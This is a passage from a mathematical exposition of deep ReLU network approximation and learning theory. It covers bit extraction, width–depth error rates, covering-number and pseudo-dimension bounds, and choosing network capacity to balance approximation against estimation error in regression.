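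The construction divides the cube into coarse cells and each coarse cell into many fine ones. Each coarse cell has one code weight (or a fixed number of them), whose digits list the coefficients of its fine cells in order. The network finds the coarse cell that contains x, fetches its code weight and decodes the digits one after another until it reaches the fine cell that contains x. This decoding is called bit extraction and dates back to work by Bartlett, Maiorov and Meir in 1998.

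A network can extract the binary digits b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on of a number θ one at a time. The first digit b₁ is 1 if θ ≥ 1/2 and 0 otherwise, and 2θ − b₁ has the remaining digits. The network repeats this step to extract the later digits, using a fixed number of layers per digit.

The digit b₁ jumps at θ = 1/2, but a ReLU network is continuous, so it has to replace the jump with a steep ramp. If θ has k binary digits, a number starting with 0 and a number starting with 1 can be as close as 2^(−k). The ramp therefore needs a slope of at least 2^k, as in the explicit maps in *Optimal Approximation Rates for Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Siegel, 2022). Since k grows with the depth, the weights become exponentially large.

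Nagler avoids this by writing the same zeros and ones in base 3, never using the digit 2, a trick credited to Ou and coauthors. Then θ is at most 1/6 if b₁ = 0 and at least 1/3 if b₁ = 1, so the ramp σ(6θ − 1) − σ(6θ − 2) equals b₁ however many digits follow. For the digits 1, 0, 1, θ = 1/3 + 1/27 = 10/27, and the ramp gives 1. The remainder 3θ − 1 is 1/9, where the ramp gives 0. Tripling 1/9 gives 1/3, where the ramp gives 1.

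We can now count cells. With W parameters the network can have about W coarse cells, and with L layers it can decode about L digits from each code weight. If every coefficient takes a bounded number of digits, there can be about WL fine cells, so the error is of order (WL)^(−β/d). A network with W parameters has at most about W layers, and at that extreme the error is of order

W^(−2β/d).

For d = 4 and β = 2, halving the error then takes twice as many parameters instead of four times as many. Yarotsky reached this rate for β ≤ 1 with networks of constant width and depth proportional to W. Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk showed that fully connected networks of width 2d + 10 achieve it up to a logarithmic factor for every β. They also showed that any rate faster than W^(−β/d) requires the depth L to grow as a power of W.

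The deepest networks store the same information in fewer weights by using more digits per weight. At ε = 0.01, d = 4 and β = 2, specifying a function in the Hölder ball takes about 10,000 bits, ignoring constants. A network of logarithmic depth spreads these bits over about 10,000 weights with a few digits each. The deepest networks use about 100 weights with about 100 binary digits each, which is more than the 53 in a double-precision number.

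### Why the weights must jump

In the Taylor construction with one coefficient per weight, a small change in f changes the weights only slightly. Bit extraction cannot have this property, because its codes come from a finite list and any two functions in the Hölder ball are joined by a continuous path inside the ball. If the codes changed continuously along every such path, they would be the same for every function in the ball.

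By a 1989 theorem of DeVore, Howard and Micchelli, no other continuous choice of W weights can improve on the order W^(−β/d), whatever the architecture. To prove this, we place one bump in each of W + 1 separate cells, with heights between −h and h, where h is of order W^(−β/d) so that every combination stays in the Hölder ball. The combinations in which at least one bump has height h or −h form a surface with the shape of a W-dimensional sphere. If the W weights vary continuously over this surface, the Borsuk–Ulam theorem implies that some function f and its negative, which are opposite points on the surface, receive the same weights. A single network then has to approximate both functions, and its error on at least one of them is h or more.

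Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk infer that gradient-based training would probably have trouble finding the faster networks. Their theorem shows only that suitable weights exist.

### The joint law for width and depth

A fully connected network has W ≈ N²L parameters, so WL ≈ N²L² and bit extraction should give an error of order (N²L²)^(−β/d). Greater width also lets each layer decode more digits. A layer of width N can decode about log N digits at once, because log N digits have only about N possible combinations (up to a power). The network therefore has about N²L code weights with L log N usable digits in each, for a total of N²L² log N. This is also the capacity V of the class when the weights are bounded, so the natural goal is an error of V^(−β/d).

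Shen, Yang and Zhang (2021), in *Optimal Approximation Rate of ReLU Networks in terms of Width and Depth*, reached this error for β ≤ 1, but used binary decoding and weights that grow exponentially with depth. Such weights increase the capacity of the class and therefore the estimation error. Ou and Bölcskei kept the weights bounded but considered only Lipschitz functions of one variable. For general β, Nagler's survey of earlier results lists Yang (2025) and Nagler and Langer (2026) as the closest, but their errors are too large by a factor of (log N)^(β/d). Nagler's theorem of October 2026 covers every β and d.

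| Result | Smoothness | Size | Largest weight | Order of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yarotsky, 2016 | whole-number β | W parameters, depth log W | a power of W | (W/log W)^(−β/d) |
| Yarotsky, 2018 | β ≤ 1 | fixed width, depth L | not tracked | L^(−2β/d) |
| Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk, 2019 | all β | width 2d + 10, depth L | not tracked | (L/log L)^(−2β/d) |
| Shen, Yang and Zhang, 2021 | β ≤ 1 | width N, depth L | exponential in L | (N²L² log N)^(−β/d) |
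| Ou and Bölcskei, 2024 | β = d = 1 | width N, depth L | 1 | (N²L² log N)^(−1) |
| Yang, 2025 | all β | width N, depth L | at least exponential in L | (N²L²)^(−β/d) |
| Nagler and Langer, 2026 | all β | width N, depth slightly above L | N | (N²L²)^(−β/d) |
| Nagler, 2026 | all β | width N, depth L | 1 | (N²L² log N)^(−β/d) |

(Apart from 2d + 10, widths, depths and weights are up to constant factors.)

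In full, Nagler's theorem states that there are constants A and C, depending only on β and d, such that for every N ≥ 2 and L ≥ 1, networks of width AN and depth AL with no weight above 1 in absolute value approximate every function in the Hölder ball to within

C · (N²L² log N)^(−β/d).

This theorem sets no condition on how N and L relate, so we can increase either or both. It implies the minimax regression rate without logarithmic factors. Both constants grow at most polynomially with d.

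### Storing differences instead of coefficients

The last logarithm came from the number of digits needed to store a coefficient. The constant term of each Taylor polynomial has to be accurate to about K^(−β), which takes about log K digits if each term is stored separately. With N²L² log N digits available, the network can then store only N²L² log N/log K coefficients. To reach the goal, it has to store each coefficient in a bounded number of digits.

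For β ≤ 1, we can use the counting argument for the metric entropy of the Hölder ball. If we round the function's values to multiples of K^(−β), they change by at most one unit from one cell to the next, so one digit per cell is enough to record the changes.

For β > 1 the differences between successive values are too large. Take f(x) = x²/2 with β = 2 and K = 100, so the required accuracy is K^(−2) = 0.0001. At x = 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 the values are 0.125, 0.13005 and 0.1352, which differ by 0.00505 and 0.00515. Each difference is about 50 times the required accuracy, and this ratio grows with K. But the second difference, the change from one difference to the next, is only 0.0001, which equals the required accuracy. Second differences of a function with β = 2 are always of order K^(−2), and in general the h-th differences, where h is β rounded up, are of order K^(−β).

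Nagler therefore rounds the coefficients and stores only the h-th differences, one digit each. For β = 2, every such difference is a whole number between −16 and 16. The network recovers the whole sequence by summing the second differences twice, using the starting difference for the first sum and the starting value for the second.

Doing this in one formula would require large weights, because the contribution of an early second difference to a later value grows with the number of steps between them. Nagler's network keeps the multipliers small by processing short segments of about log N cells and passing the current value and its lower differences from each segment to the next.

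In more than one dimension, the cells have to form a single sequence, and jumping from the end of one row to the start of the next would create large differences. No ordering of the cells avoids this, even for f(x) = x₁. Nagler inserts filler values between the rows, computed from polynomials that join the rows smoothly, which makes the sequence about twice as long.

The higher derivatives don't need to be approximated as accurately because the polynomial multiplies them by higher powers of 1/K. They are also less smooth, but the lower accuracy requirement offsets this, so lower-order differences suffice.

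Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk had already stored one digit per coefficient. They predicted each cell's coefficients from those of the previous cell and stored the corrections, which lie between −3 and 3, as base-7 digits. But they did not track the size of the weights or use width to decode several digits at once. Their fixed-width version also decodes every coefficient from scratch, which adds a logarithmic factor. Nagler's construction has none of these limitations.

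A continuous network cannot assign every point to the right cell, so it fails in thin strips along the cell boundaries. To make the bound hold on the whole cube, Nagler evaluates the network at 2d + 1 points, shifted slightly along the diagonal, and takes the median. At most d of the points fall in strips, so the median lies between two correct values. Earlier constructions used 3^d copies of the network. At d = 10, that is 59,049 copies instead of 21.

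The log N factor is small in practice. For β = 2, the digits are in base 34, so a layer decodes two at once only when N reaches 34² = 1,156. The factor matters mainly because it makes the approximation error match the capacity up to a constant.

### The matching lower limit

With bounded weights, no construction can improve on Nagler's rate. If every function in the Hölder ball has a network within ε of it, then by the triangle inequality, any two functions in the ball that are more than 3ε apart have networks more than ε apart. The network class therefore contains at least as many functions with pairwise distances above ε as the ball contains with pairwise distances above 3ε. Achour, Foucault and colleagues (2022) begin their proofs in *A general approximation lower bound in L^p norm* with this comparison.

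The logarithm of the length of the longest such list is of order ε^(−d/β), the metric entropy of the ball. The logarithm for the network class is at most of order V. So ε^(−d/β) is at most a constant times V, and

ε ≥ c · V^(−β/d), with V = N²L² log N.

Ou and Bölcskei showed that a weight bound B enters the capacity only as log(NB). The limit is therefore the same if the weights can grow as a fixed power of N. It also applies to any class of functions with the same capacity, even if the class doesn't consist of networks.

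This proof fails for unbounded weights because the metric entropy in terms of the largest gap is then infinite. Yarotsky instead uses a combinatorial argument with the same small bumps as in the entropy count, one in each of K^d cells, except that each bump now either has height cK^(−β) or is absent. A network class that approximates every combination to within a third of the bump height can produce every pattern of high and low values at the K^d centres. The largest number of points for which a class can do this is essentially its pseudo-dimension. For ReLU networks, this number is known to be at most of order WL log W, and also at most of order W². The error is therefore at least of order (WL log W)^(−β/d), and also at least of order W^(−2β/d), however large the weights.

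Nagler translates this limit into width and depth and finds that it matches N²L² log N if the width stays fixed or if the depth is at most a power of the width. The remaining open case is when the width grows but log L grows much faster than log N. In these very deep, narrow networks, unbounded weights might reduce the error further, but only slightly. At N = 100 and L = 10^12, the two bounds differ by a factor of 7^(β/d), apart from constants. The answer depends on the exact pseudo-dimension of such networks, which is also unknown.

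Excess risk is an average, but requiring a ReLU network to be accurate only on most of the cube does not make Hölder functions substantially easier to approximate. The argument with bumps does not prove this, because a network could be wrong at all the centres and still have a small average error. Achour and colleagues proved it by showing that the lower limit for the mean p-th power error, with any finite p, is still (WL)^(−β/d) up to logarithmic factors.

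These limits apply to the worst function in the ball, and particular functions can be far easier to approximate. For example, a network of size log(1/ε) approximates x² to within ε.

### How much depth multiplication needs

Very deep networks use most of their layers for decoding. Multiplication takes fewer layers, and their number does not have to grow with the accuracy. A single wide layer can produce a sawtooth with about N teeth, so in Nagler's construction the multiplication error falls like N^(−L) and a fixed depth is enough. That depth depends on β because the error must fall faster for smoother targets.

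Yarotsky's lower bound for networks of fixed depth shows that this is unavoidable. Along any straight line, a ReLU network with L hidden layers and U units in total has at most (2U)^L linear pieces. On a line of length 1, at least one piece therefore has length ℓ ≥ (2U)^(−L). If the target has curvature of at least c along the line, the network's error reaches at least cℓ²/16 somewhere on that piece. The error is therefore at least of order U^(−2L), or N^(−2L) when L is fixed.

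At fixed depth, the rate W^(−β/d) is equivalent to N^(−2β/d). A ReLU network can reach this rate only if L is at least β/d. For d = 1 and β = 10, the network needs at least ten hidden layers, however wide they are.

Smooth activation functions do not have this problem because they are already curved. Take the softplus function s(t) = log(1 + e^t), a smoothed ReLU. For a small number h,

(4/h²) · (s(hx) + s(−hx) − 2 log 2) = x² − h²x⁴/24 + smaller terms.

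Two units in one layer thus approximate x² on [0,1] with an error of about 0.0004 at h = 0.1 and 0.000004 at h = 0.01. Greater accuracy requires larger weights (400 and 40,000 in these two cases) rather than more layers.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved a general theorem establishing this advantage in *Smoothness Adaptivity in Constant-Depth Neural Networks*. For smooth activations such as the sigmoid, tanh and GELU, networks with five or six hidden layers, depending on how we measure the error, reach the rate W^(−β/d) for every β. Earlier results needed only one hidden layer but did not control the weights. Liu and colleagues bound the weights by a power of 1/ε, though the power can be high. For d = 4 and β = 2, the bound is of order ε^(−8), or 100 million at ε = 0.1. Allowing weights this large increases the capacity by only a logarithmic factor.

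They suggest that their result helps explain why modern language models use smooth activations. The lower bound above only weakly supports this, because it restricts ReLU networks of fixed depth only when β/d exceeds the number of hidden layers. With hundreds or thousands of inputs, the target would have to be extraordinarily smooth to meet that condition.

Other activations can change the rate itself. For the sigmoid, known bounds rule out errors that fall faster than W^(−4β/d), but nobody knows whether networks with unrestricted weights can achieve that rate. If a network may use a sine function as well as the ReLU, Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk obtain an error of exp(−c√W) by encoding all the information about the target in the digits of a single weight. They do not think anyone could build such a network in practice.

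Li and colleagues calculated how large the weights must be for a small network to reach a given error. They designed an activation for which networks of fixed depth, width N and weights up to size B have an error of order (N² log(NB))^(−β/d) when β ≤ 1, so larger weights can replace width. For a network of fixed size to reach error ε, log B must be of order ε^(−d/β). At ε = 0.1, d = 4 and β = 1, that is 10,000, apart from constants, which means weights with thousands of digits before the decimal point. The error of a fixed-depth ReLU network stays at order (N² log N)^(−β/d) however large its weights are.

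## The estimation term: how network complexity is measured

The estimation term is V/n, so we need a bound on the capacity V of the network class. We can get one by rounding every weight to a grid and counting the networks that remain. Alternatively, we can find how many data points the networks can fit in every possible pattern, which gives a slightly weaker bound but works for weights of any size.

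### Counting networks with rounded weights

Moving every weight slightly moves the output only slightly, so the networks whose weights lie on a fine enough grid cover the whole class. How fine the grid has to be depends on how much the layers amplify rounding errors. A unit adds up to N inputs, each multiplied by a weight of at most B, so an error of δ in every input can become an error of NBδ in the sum. Over L layers an early error can grow by a factor of (NB)^L. Ou and Bölcskei use the following bound: if no weight moves by more than η, the output moves by at most

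L(N + 1)^L B^(L−1) · η.

Keeping this below ε takes about log(L(N + 1)^L B^L/ε) binary digits per weight. The network has about N²L weights, and the logarithm of the number of grid networks is the number of weights times the digits in each. Theorem 2.1 of Ou and Bölcskei follows, for B ≥ 1 and ε < 1/2:

log covering number ≤ 30 · N²L · log((N + 1)^L B^L/ε).

The right-hand side is 30 times the sum of N²L² log((N + 1)B) and N²L log(1/ε). The first term contains L² because a deeper network has more weights and each weight must be specified to more digits. In regression, 1/ε is at most a power of NL, so the second term is never of larger order than the first. With B = 1, the capacity is therefore of order N²L² log N.

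Ou and Bölcskei proved a lower bound of the same form for widths and depths of at least 60, so in that range this count is too high by at most a constant factor, even though many settings of the weights produce nearly the same function. In their construction, half of the layers build a piecewise linear function of one variable with about N²L corners, whose heights we can choose freely. The other half amplify this function, and each extra layer can multiply it by about NB/2. The heights therefore range over an interval whose length is exponential in L, so each corner has about (NB)^(cL)/ε distinguishable heights for some constant c. Multiplying the number of corners by the logarithm of the number of heights matches the upper bound up to a constant. The lower bound's constant is poor, at about 1/92,000,000 compared with 30 in the upper bound.

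When the weights are bounded, clipping the output to [−1, 1] doesn't lower the order of V, even though it would flatten these functions, which take very large values. Clipped networks approximate the Hölder ball at Nagler's rate, so their entropy must be at least that of the ball at that accuracy, which is again of order N²L² log N.

### Pseudo-dimension

The pseudo-dimension of a class of functions is the largest m for which we can choose m inputs, and a threshold at each, so that functions in the class lie above and below the thresholds in all 2^m patterns. For straight lines a + bx it is 2. If we plot each input and its threshold as a point, a line can pass above or below each of two points in any combination. But for any three points, either no line passes above only the middle one, or no line passes below only the middle one.

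Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, showed that the largest pseudo-dimension of a ReLU network with W parameters and L layers lies between

c · WL log(W/L) and C · WL log W

for constants c and C. The two orders agree unless L is almost as large as W.

To prove the upper bound, we fix m inputs and treat the weights as variables. Whether a first-layer unit is on or off for a given input depends on the sign of a linear function of the weights. By a classical lemma, m polynomials of degree q in w variables have at most 2(2emq/w)^w combinations of signs, which is far below 2^m once m is much larger than w. So the first layer splits the space of weights into a limited number of regions. Within each region, the on-off pattern of that layer stays the same, and the inputs to the second layer are polynomials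 in the weights of the first two layers. We then apply the lemma again, split each region further, and continue to the output.

Each layer multiplies the number of regions by a factor whose exponent is Wᵢ, the number of parameters up to and including layer i. The logarithm of the total is therefore about ΣWᵢ times a logarithmic factor. The network can fit all 2^m patterns only if m is no larger than this. Since a first-layer weight counts in every Wᵢ and an output weight counts only once, ΣWᵢ can be nearly as large as WL when most parameters are near the input. Bartlett and colleagues conclude that parameters near the input probably add more complexity than those near the output. The rounding argument supports this conclusion, because an error in an early weight passes through more layers that amplify it.

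The lower bound uses bit extraction. The network can decode about L log(W/L) binary digits from each of about W weights. We can choose these digits freely, so the network can fit every pattern at about WL log(W/L) points. This method cannot give a better bound, because the last digit of a number flips 2^k − 1 times as the number runs through all values with k binary digits, and a piecewise linear network can produce that many flips only if k is at most of order L log(W/L).

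### The same 106 parameters, shallow and deep

Two networks with 106 parameters each illustrate the effect of depth. Both have one input and weights of at most 1, and the accuracy is ε = 0.01 in both cases. The first network has one hidden layer of 35 units, and the second has four hidden layers of 5 units each.

For the rounding count, suppose that rounding changes each weight by at most η. In the shallow network, each hidden value is at most 2 and changes by at most 2η, so the output changes by at most 35 × (2η + 2η) + η = 141η. The same calculation, applied layer by layer to the deep network, gives a bound of 6,836η.

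For a one-variable network, we can also bound the pseudo-dimension by counting bends. If the class can produce every pattern of values above and below the thresholds at m inputs, then one network f lies alternately above and below them and another network g does the opposite. The difference f − g therefore changes sign between every two neighbouring inputs, or m − 1 times. In the shallow network, f and g have at most 35 bends each, so f − g has at most 71 linear pieces and changes sign at most 71 times, which means m is at most 72.

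| | One hidden layer of 35 units | Four hidden layers of 5 units |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters W | 106 | 106 |
| Output error per unit of rounding error, at most | 141 | 6,836 |
| Binary digits per weight, with sign | 15 | 21 |
| Bits to specify a rounded network | 1,590 | 2,226 |
| Linear pieces, at most | 36 | 1,296 |
| ΣWᵢ | 176 | 326 |
| Pseudo-dimension limit from the general theorem | 2,041 | 4,003 |
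| Pseudo-dimension limit from counting bends | 72 | 2,592 |

The deep network is more complex by every measure, although it has no more parameters. Each of its layers acts on every linear piece from the earlier layers, so the number of pieces multiplies from layer to layer, whereas each unit in the shallow network adds one bend. The general theorem is also very loose here. In the shallow case, its limit is 28 times the one obtained by counting bends.

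### From patterns to a cover

The oracle inequality uses a covering number, so we have to bound that number in terms of the pseudo-dimension P. We clip each network's output to [−1, 1] and divide this range into levels δ apart. If we know whether a network f lies above each level at each of n inputs, which takes about 2n/δ yes-or-no answers, we know its values there to within δ. By Sauer's lemma, a class with pseudo-dimension P allows at most (2en/(δP))^P combinations of these answers. With δ of order 1/n, the logarithm of this bound is at most about 2P log n, so the estimation term is of order P(log n)/n, as in the version that Li and colleagues give.

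The cover only has to be accurate at finitely many inputs, which is enough for the oracle inequality of Li and colleagues. But it costs a logarithm. With rounded weights, greater accuracy adds log(1/ε) to the digits that each weight already needs. With the pseudo-dimension, log n multiplies the whole bound. For ReLU networks of fixed depth the two estimates of V are

N² log(nNB) and N² log N · log n,

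up to constants, and we may use the smaller. At N = 100 and n = 10,000, ignoring those constants, rounding gives the smaller one until B reaches about 10^12.

### What large weights do

Weight size enters V only through the factor log(NB). This factor doubles when B increases from 1 to N and quadruples when B increases from 1 to N³. Nagler uses this by first constructing networks with weights of order N, then converting them into networks with bounded weights without changing the order of the width or depth.

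Weights that grow exponentially with depth increase the capacity more. If B = N^L, then log(NB) = (L + 1) log N, and V rises to order N²L³ log N. With N = 100 and L = 10, the capacity is 11 times as large as with B = 1. For networks of this shape, the larger weights do not improve the order of the approximation error.

Two ReLU units are enough to show why the entropy in terms of the largest gap is infinite when the weights have no bound. The function

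σ(k(x − t)) − σ(k(x − t) − 1)

is a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 between t and t + 1/k. Two such ramps that start 1/k apart differ by 1 at some point. With slopes up to k there are thus about k ramps on the unit interval that all differ from one another by 1, and it takes log k bits to say which one we mean. As k grows without limit, so does the number of ramps. Clipping does not help, because the ramps already lie between 0 and 1.

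These ramps need not be hard to learn, even though their entropy is infinite. Two steep ramps that start close together differ only on a short interval, so their mean squared difference is small if few inputs fall there. The pseudo-dimension reflects this. A ramp exceeds a threshold between 0 and 1 exactly when the line k(x − t) does, so ramps of any slope have pseudo-dimension 2, like lines.

Ou and Bölcskei bound the entropy of clipped ReLU networks with weights of any size. In root-mean-square distance, the entropy is at most a constant times N²L² log(NL) · log(1/ε) for any distribution of the inputs. *Approximation and learning of anisotropic and mixed smooth functions* (2026) uses the same kind of link between pseudo-dimension and entropy to prove lower bounds on approximation error.

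Another option is to limit the slope of the function instead of the weights. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) does this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Crossing the line where a unit switches on changes the function's slope by that unit's coefficient. If the slope is at most λ on both sides, the coefficient is at most 2λ. Any such network on a ball therefore has an equivalent form with bounded parameters, so the entropy of the class is finite again.

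Networks with ReLU and similar activations have a finite pseudo-dimension, but those with some other activations do not. Li and colleagues designed an activation that is a triangular wave for positive inputs. A large enough weight makes it oscillate as often as we like, so the pseudo-dimension is infinite at every width and depth. For such networks, they control the estimation term through the bound on the weights.

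Other bounds use norms of the weight matrices and need not grow with the width. They matter mainly for networks with more parameters than data points.

### Sparse networks and low precision

Now suppose that at most s weights may be nonzero, and that the training data may determine which ones. Ou and Bölcskei's bound for this class is

log covering number ≤ C · min(s, N²L) · log((N + 1)^L B^L/ε).

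When only s of the W weights are active, the bound counts s weights instead of W, with the same number of digits per weight. Listing the positions of the active weights takes at most about s log W bits, which is no larger in order than the number of bits needed for their digits. The corresponding lower bound replaces N inside the logarithm with √(s/L) when √(s/L) is smaller, so the upper and lower bounds can differ by a logarithmic factor.

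An active weight therefore adds about as much capacity to a sparse network as to a fully connected one. A limit on s helps when a construction leaves most weights at zero, as Schmidt-Hieber's does. His networks have width N, about log N layers and about N log N active weights, whereas a fully connected network of that shape has about N² log N. At N = 1,000, the limit on s reduces the capacity about a thousandfold. But a good rate doesn't require sparsity. Kohler and Langer's fully connected networks reach the same order of error with the same order of depth and a width of only √N, so they too have about N log N parameters. Fitting them also doesn't require a search for the right set of nonzero weights.

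Finite precision also limits capacity. With 16-bit weights, a fixed architecture with W parameters can represent at most 2^(16W) functions, so V is at most of order W at any depth. Ou and Bölcskei prove that for weights with k binary digits, the entropy is of order N²L times the smaller of k and the number of digits the rounding argument requires. At N = 100 and L = 10, the rounding argument requires more than 66 digits per weight. In networks with 16-bit weights, adding layers at a fixed parameter count would therefore no longer add capacity.

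### Weights that describe the same function

Some of the parameters in a ReLU network are redundant. For any c > 0 we have σ(ct) = cσ(t), so we can multiply a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by c, divide its outgoing weights by c, and leave the function unchanged. We can also reorder the units within a layer. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, used both facts to prove that

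covering number ≤ (C/G) · ε^(−(W−H)),

where H is the number of hidden units, G is the number of ways to reorder them within their layers, and C depends on the architecture and the weight bound. Rounding without regard to symmetry gives the exponent W, so each hidden unit in effect removes one parameter. For each fixed architecture whose hidden layers have at least two units, Deng and colleagues also proved a lower bound with the exponent W − H.

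They showed that no other sufficiently smooth rule for changing the weights preserves the function of every network. A particular network may have more redundancy, for example if one of its units never switches on. The rescaling argument fails for activations such as the sigmoid and tanh.

In the 106-parameter networks, the saving comes from rescaling the hidden units. Starting at the first layer, we scale each hidden unit up until its largest incoming parameter is exactly 1 in absolute value, and shrink its outgoing weights to compensate. Continuing layer by layer keeps every weight within the bound. For each hidden unit, we then record only the position and sign of that largest parameter instead of all its digits.

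In the shallow network each unit has two incoming parameters, so this takes 2 bits instead of 15, and the total falls from 1,590 bits to 1,135. The order of the units does not matter either, so the length of the list can be divided by 35!, or about 10^40. This saves another 133 bits and leaves about 1,000. In the deep network the same steps reduce 2,226 bits to about 1,840. The saving is smaller because most units have six incoming parameters, and rescaling removes only one of them.

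Rescaling removes a fraction H/W of the parameters, which is at most one over the average number of incoming parameters per hidden unit. Every hidden unit has at least one incoming weight and a bias, so this fraction is never more than half. In a deep network of constant width N, it is about 1/(N + 1), or 1% at N = 100. Reordering saves about NL log N, which is small compared with N²L² log N.

Symmetry therefore changes the constant in the estimation term but not the exponent of n. That exponent depends on how fast V must grow as the approximation error falls, and multiplying V by a constant does not change this rate. Accounting for further redundancy could not improve the exponent either, because the entropy of the Hölder ball sets a lower bound on V however we count the parameters.

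The reduced count matters more when the architecture stays fixed and the target is a network with that architecture. In that case, Deng and colleagues proved that the worst-case excess risk of any estimator is at least about γ²(W − H)/n for large n, under mild conditions on the inputs and with normal noise of variance γ². The bound is about 71γ²/n for the shallow network above and 86γ²/n for the deep one.

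## Balancing the two terms: the best network size for a given sample

The best ReLU networks of capacity V approximate the Hölder ball with an error of order V^(−β/d), and the estimation term is of order V/n. Putting both into the oracle inequality, and assuming that training gets close to the lowest possible loss, gives

excess risk ≤ constant × (V^(−2β/d) + V/n).

We can't change β or d, and the sample is whatever we have, but we can choose V.

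### The best capacity

The two terms are equal when V^(1 + 2β/d) = n. That means

V = n^(d/(2β+d)),

and each term is then n^(−2β/(2β+d)). Setting the derivative to zero puts the exact minimum at V = (2βn/d)^(d/(2β+d)), which differs only by a constant factor. The resulting rate is Stone's minimax rate, so no other estimator can do better by more than a constant.

With β = 2, d = 4 and a million observations, the two terms are 1/V and V/1,000,000, and both equal 0.001 at V = 1,000. Constants multiply both terms in the actual theorems, so these numbers are only orders of magnitude. The table gives the best V and the resulting size of each term for other targets, also at n = 10^6.

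| Input dimension d | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100; 0.0001 | 16; 0.000016 | 5; 0.000005 |
| 4 | 10,000; 0.01 | 1,000; 0.001 | 100; 0.0001 |
| 10 | 100,000; 0.1 | 19,000; 0.019 | 2,200; 0.0022 |
| 100 | 760,000; 0.76 | 590,000; 0.59 | 360,000; 0.36 |

Rougher targets and higher dimensions need larger networks. In every cell the risk is V/n, the capacity per observation. The last row is useless in practice, because predicting zero everywhere already has an excess risk of at most 1 for any target in the ball.

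At the exact minimum, the estimation term is 2β/d times the approximation term. With β = 2 and d = 100, the approximation term is 25 times the estimation term, so most of the remaining error comes from the network's limited size, even though enlarging it would increase the total error.

The same calculation applies beyond networks. Let H(κ) be the metric entropy of the class of targets at resolution κ, and let κ solve κ² = H(κ)/n. For the Hölder ball, H(κ) is of order κ^(−d/β), so κ² is again of order n^(−2β/(2β+d)). Ou and Bölcskei show that empirical risk minimization over a bounded class reaches an excess risk of order κ² if the class approximates every target to within a constant multiple of κ and its own entropy is at most a constant multiple of H(κ). Together, these conditions mean that the class must be about as large as the class of targets.

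The risk bound shrinks more slowly with n when a network's capacity is too large for its approximation error. Schmidt-Hieber's sparse networks of width N have an approximation error of about N^(−β/d), and dropping the sparsity limit raises their capacity from about N to about N², up to logarithms. Kong and Kim (2024), in *Posterior concentrations of fully-connected Bayesian neural networks with general priors*, point out that this capacity is too large for an optimal rate. If we still assume an error of N^(−β/d), the balance becomes N^(−2β/d) = N²/n, which gives a risk bound of n^(−β/(β+d)). In our example that is 0.01 instead of 0.001. The bound is worse because the analysis assumes that the larger class approximates no better than the sparse networks it contains. Kohler and Langer avoid this loss with fully connected networks of width √N, whose weights may grow as a power of the network's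 size. Kong and Kim do so with networks of the same shape whose weights stay below a fixed constant.

### A network of the wrong size

Suppose that we let the capacity grow as V = n^a for some a between 0 and 1. The approximation term is then n^(−2βa/d) and the estimation term is n^(−(1−a)). The slower of the two dominates, so the bound falls like n to the power

−min(2βa/d, 1 − a).

As a increases, the first number in the brackets rises and the second falls. They are equal when a = d/(2β+d). The network is too small below that value and too large above it.

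For β = 2 and d = 4, the exponent is min(a, 1 − a). With a million observations, V = 32 and V = 32,000 both give a bound of about 0.03, about thirty times the best value of 0.001. The two mistakes raise the bound equally here only because 2β = d. In general, a capacity c times too large multiplies the estimation term by c, while a capacity c times too small multiplies the approximation term by c^(2β/d). In high dimension it is therefore safer to err on the small side. At β = 2 and d = 20, a network with four times the best capacity has four times the estimation term, but one with a quarter of the best capacity has only 1.3 times the approximation term. For smooth targets of one variable, it is safer to err on the large side. At β = 2 and d = 1, a network with a quarter of the best capacity has 256 times the approximation term.

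At a = 0, where the network has a fixed size, the bound stops improving once the estimation term falls below the approximation term. At a = 1, the estimation term no longer shrinks with n. But V/n is only an upper bound on the error from choosing a network using noisy data, so networks with as much capacity as data could still predict well.

### What a square-root estimation term would cost

The balance shows how much depends on having V/n rather than √(V/n). With the square root, we would set V^(−2β/d) = √(V/n), which gives

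V = n^(d/(4β+d)) and a risk of n^(−2β/(4β+d)).

In the example, this means V = 100 and a risk of 0.01. Lowering the bound to 0.001 would take a billion observations instead of a million. The bound's exponent could not exceed 1/2 however smooth the target was, whereas the true exponent approaches 1 as smoothness increases.

In high dimension the difference between the exponents almost disappears, because the slow decrease in approximation error limits both bounds. At β = 2 and d = 100, the exponents are 0.037 and 0.038.

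### From capacity to width and depth

The balance fixes only V = N²L² log N, and many combinations of width and depth have the same V. They differ in the number of parameters, which is about N²L. Ignoring constants, each of these has a capacity of about 1,000:

| Width N | Depth L | Parameters, about N²L |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 1 | 360 |
| 5 | 5 | 125 |
| 2 | 19 | 76 |

If the depth L stays fixed as n grows, the number of parameters has to grow like V, up to a logarithmic factor. If the width stays fixed, both L and the number of parameters have to grow like √V. If width and depth grow together, the number of parameters is about V^(3/4). Ou and Bölcskei's theorem for Lipschitz functions of one variable keeps the width fixed. The best V in that case is n^(1/3), so the depth is of order n^(1/6), or about 10 for a million observations, ignoring constants.

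The deep network has fewer parameters than the wide one but no better rate, because the two-term bound depends only on approximation error and capacity, which are the same for both networks.

Jiao, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Nonparametric Regression on Approximate Manifolds*, compare network shapes by the logarithm of the number of parameters they need, and conclude that deep networks of fixed width are twice as efficient as wide networks of fixed depth. They also claim that if the deep network reaches the optimal rate with n observations, the wide one needs about n². That does not follow from the saving in parameters, because their own bounds for the two networks have the same exponent at the same n.

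When d is much larger than β, the best V is almost n, so a network of fixed width needs a depth of about √n, or about a thousand layers for a million observations. Jiao and colleagues suggest this depth as a qualitative guide and add that deeper networks can be harder to optimize. Networks this deep and narrow also rely on bit extraction, which requires weights that change discontinuously with the target function. Gradient descent may well not find such weights.

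### Trading width for larger or more precise weights

The triangular-wave activation of Li and colleagues, unlike the ReLU, lets larger weights replace width at fixed depth. Their regression theorem covers β ≤ 1 and networks with at most 19 hidden layers. It gives the minimax rate, without logarithmic factors, for every width N ≥ 2d + 3 and weight bound B ≥ 1 that satisfy

N² log(eNB) ≍ n^(d/(2β+d)),

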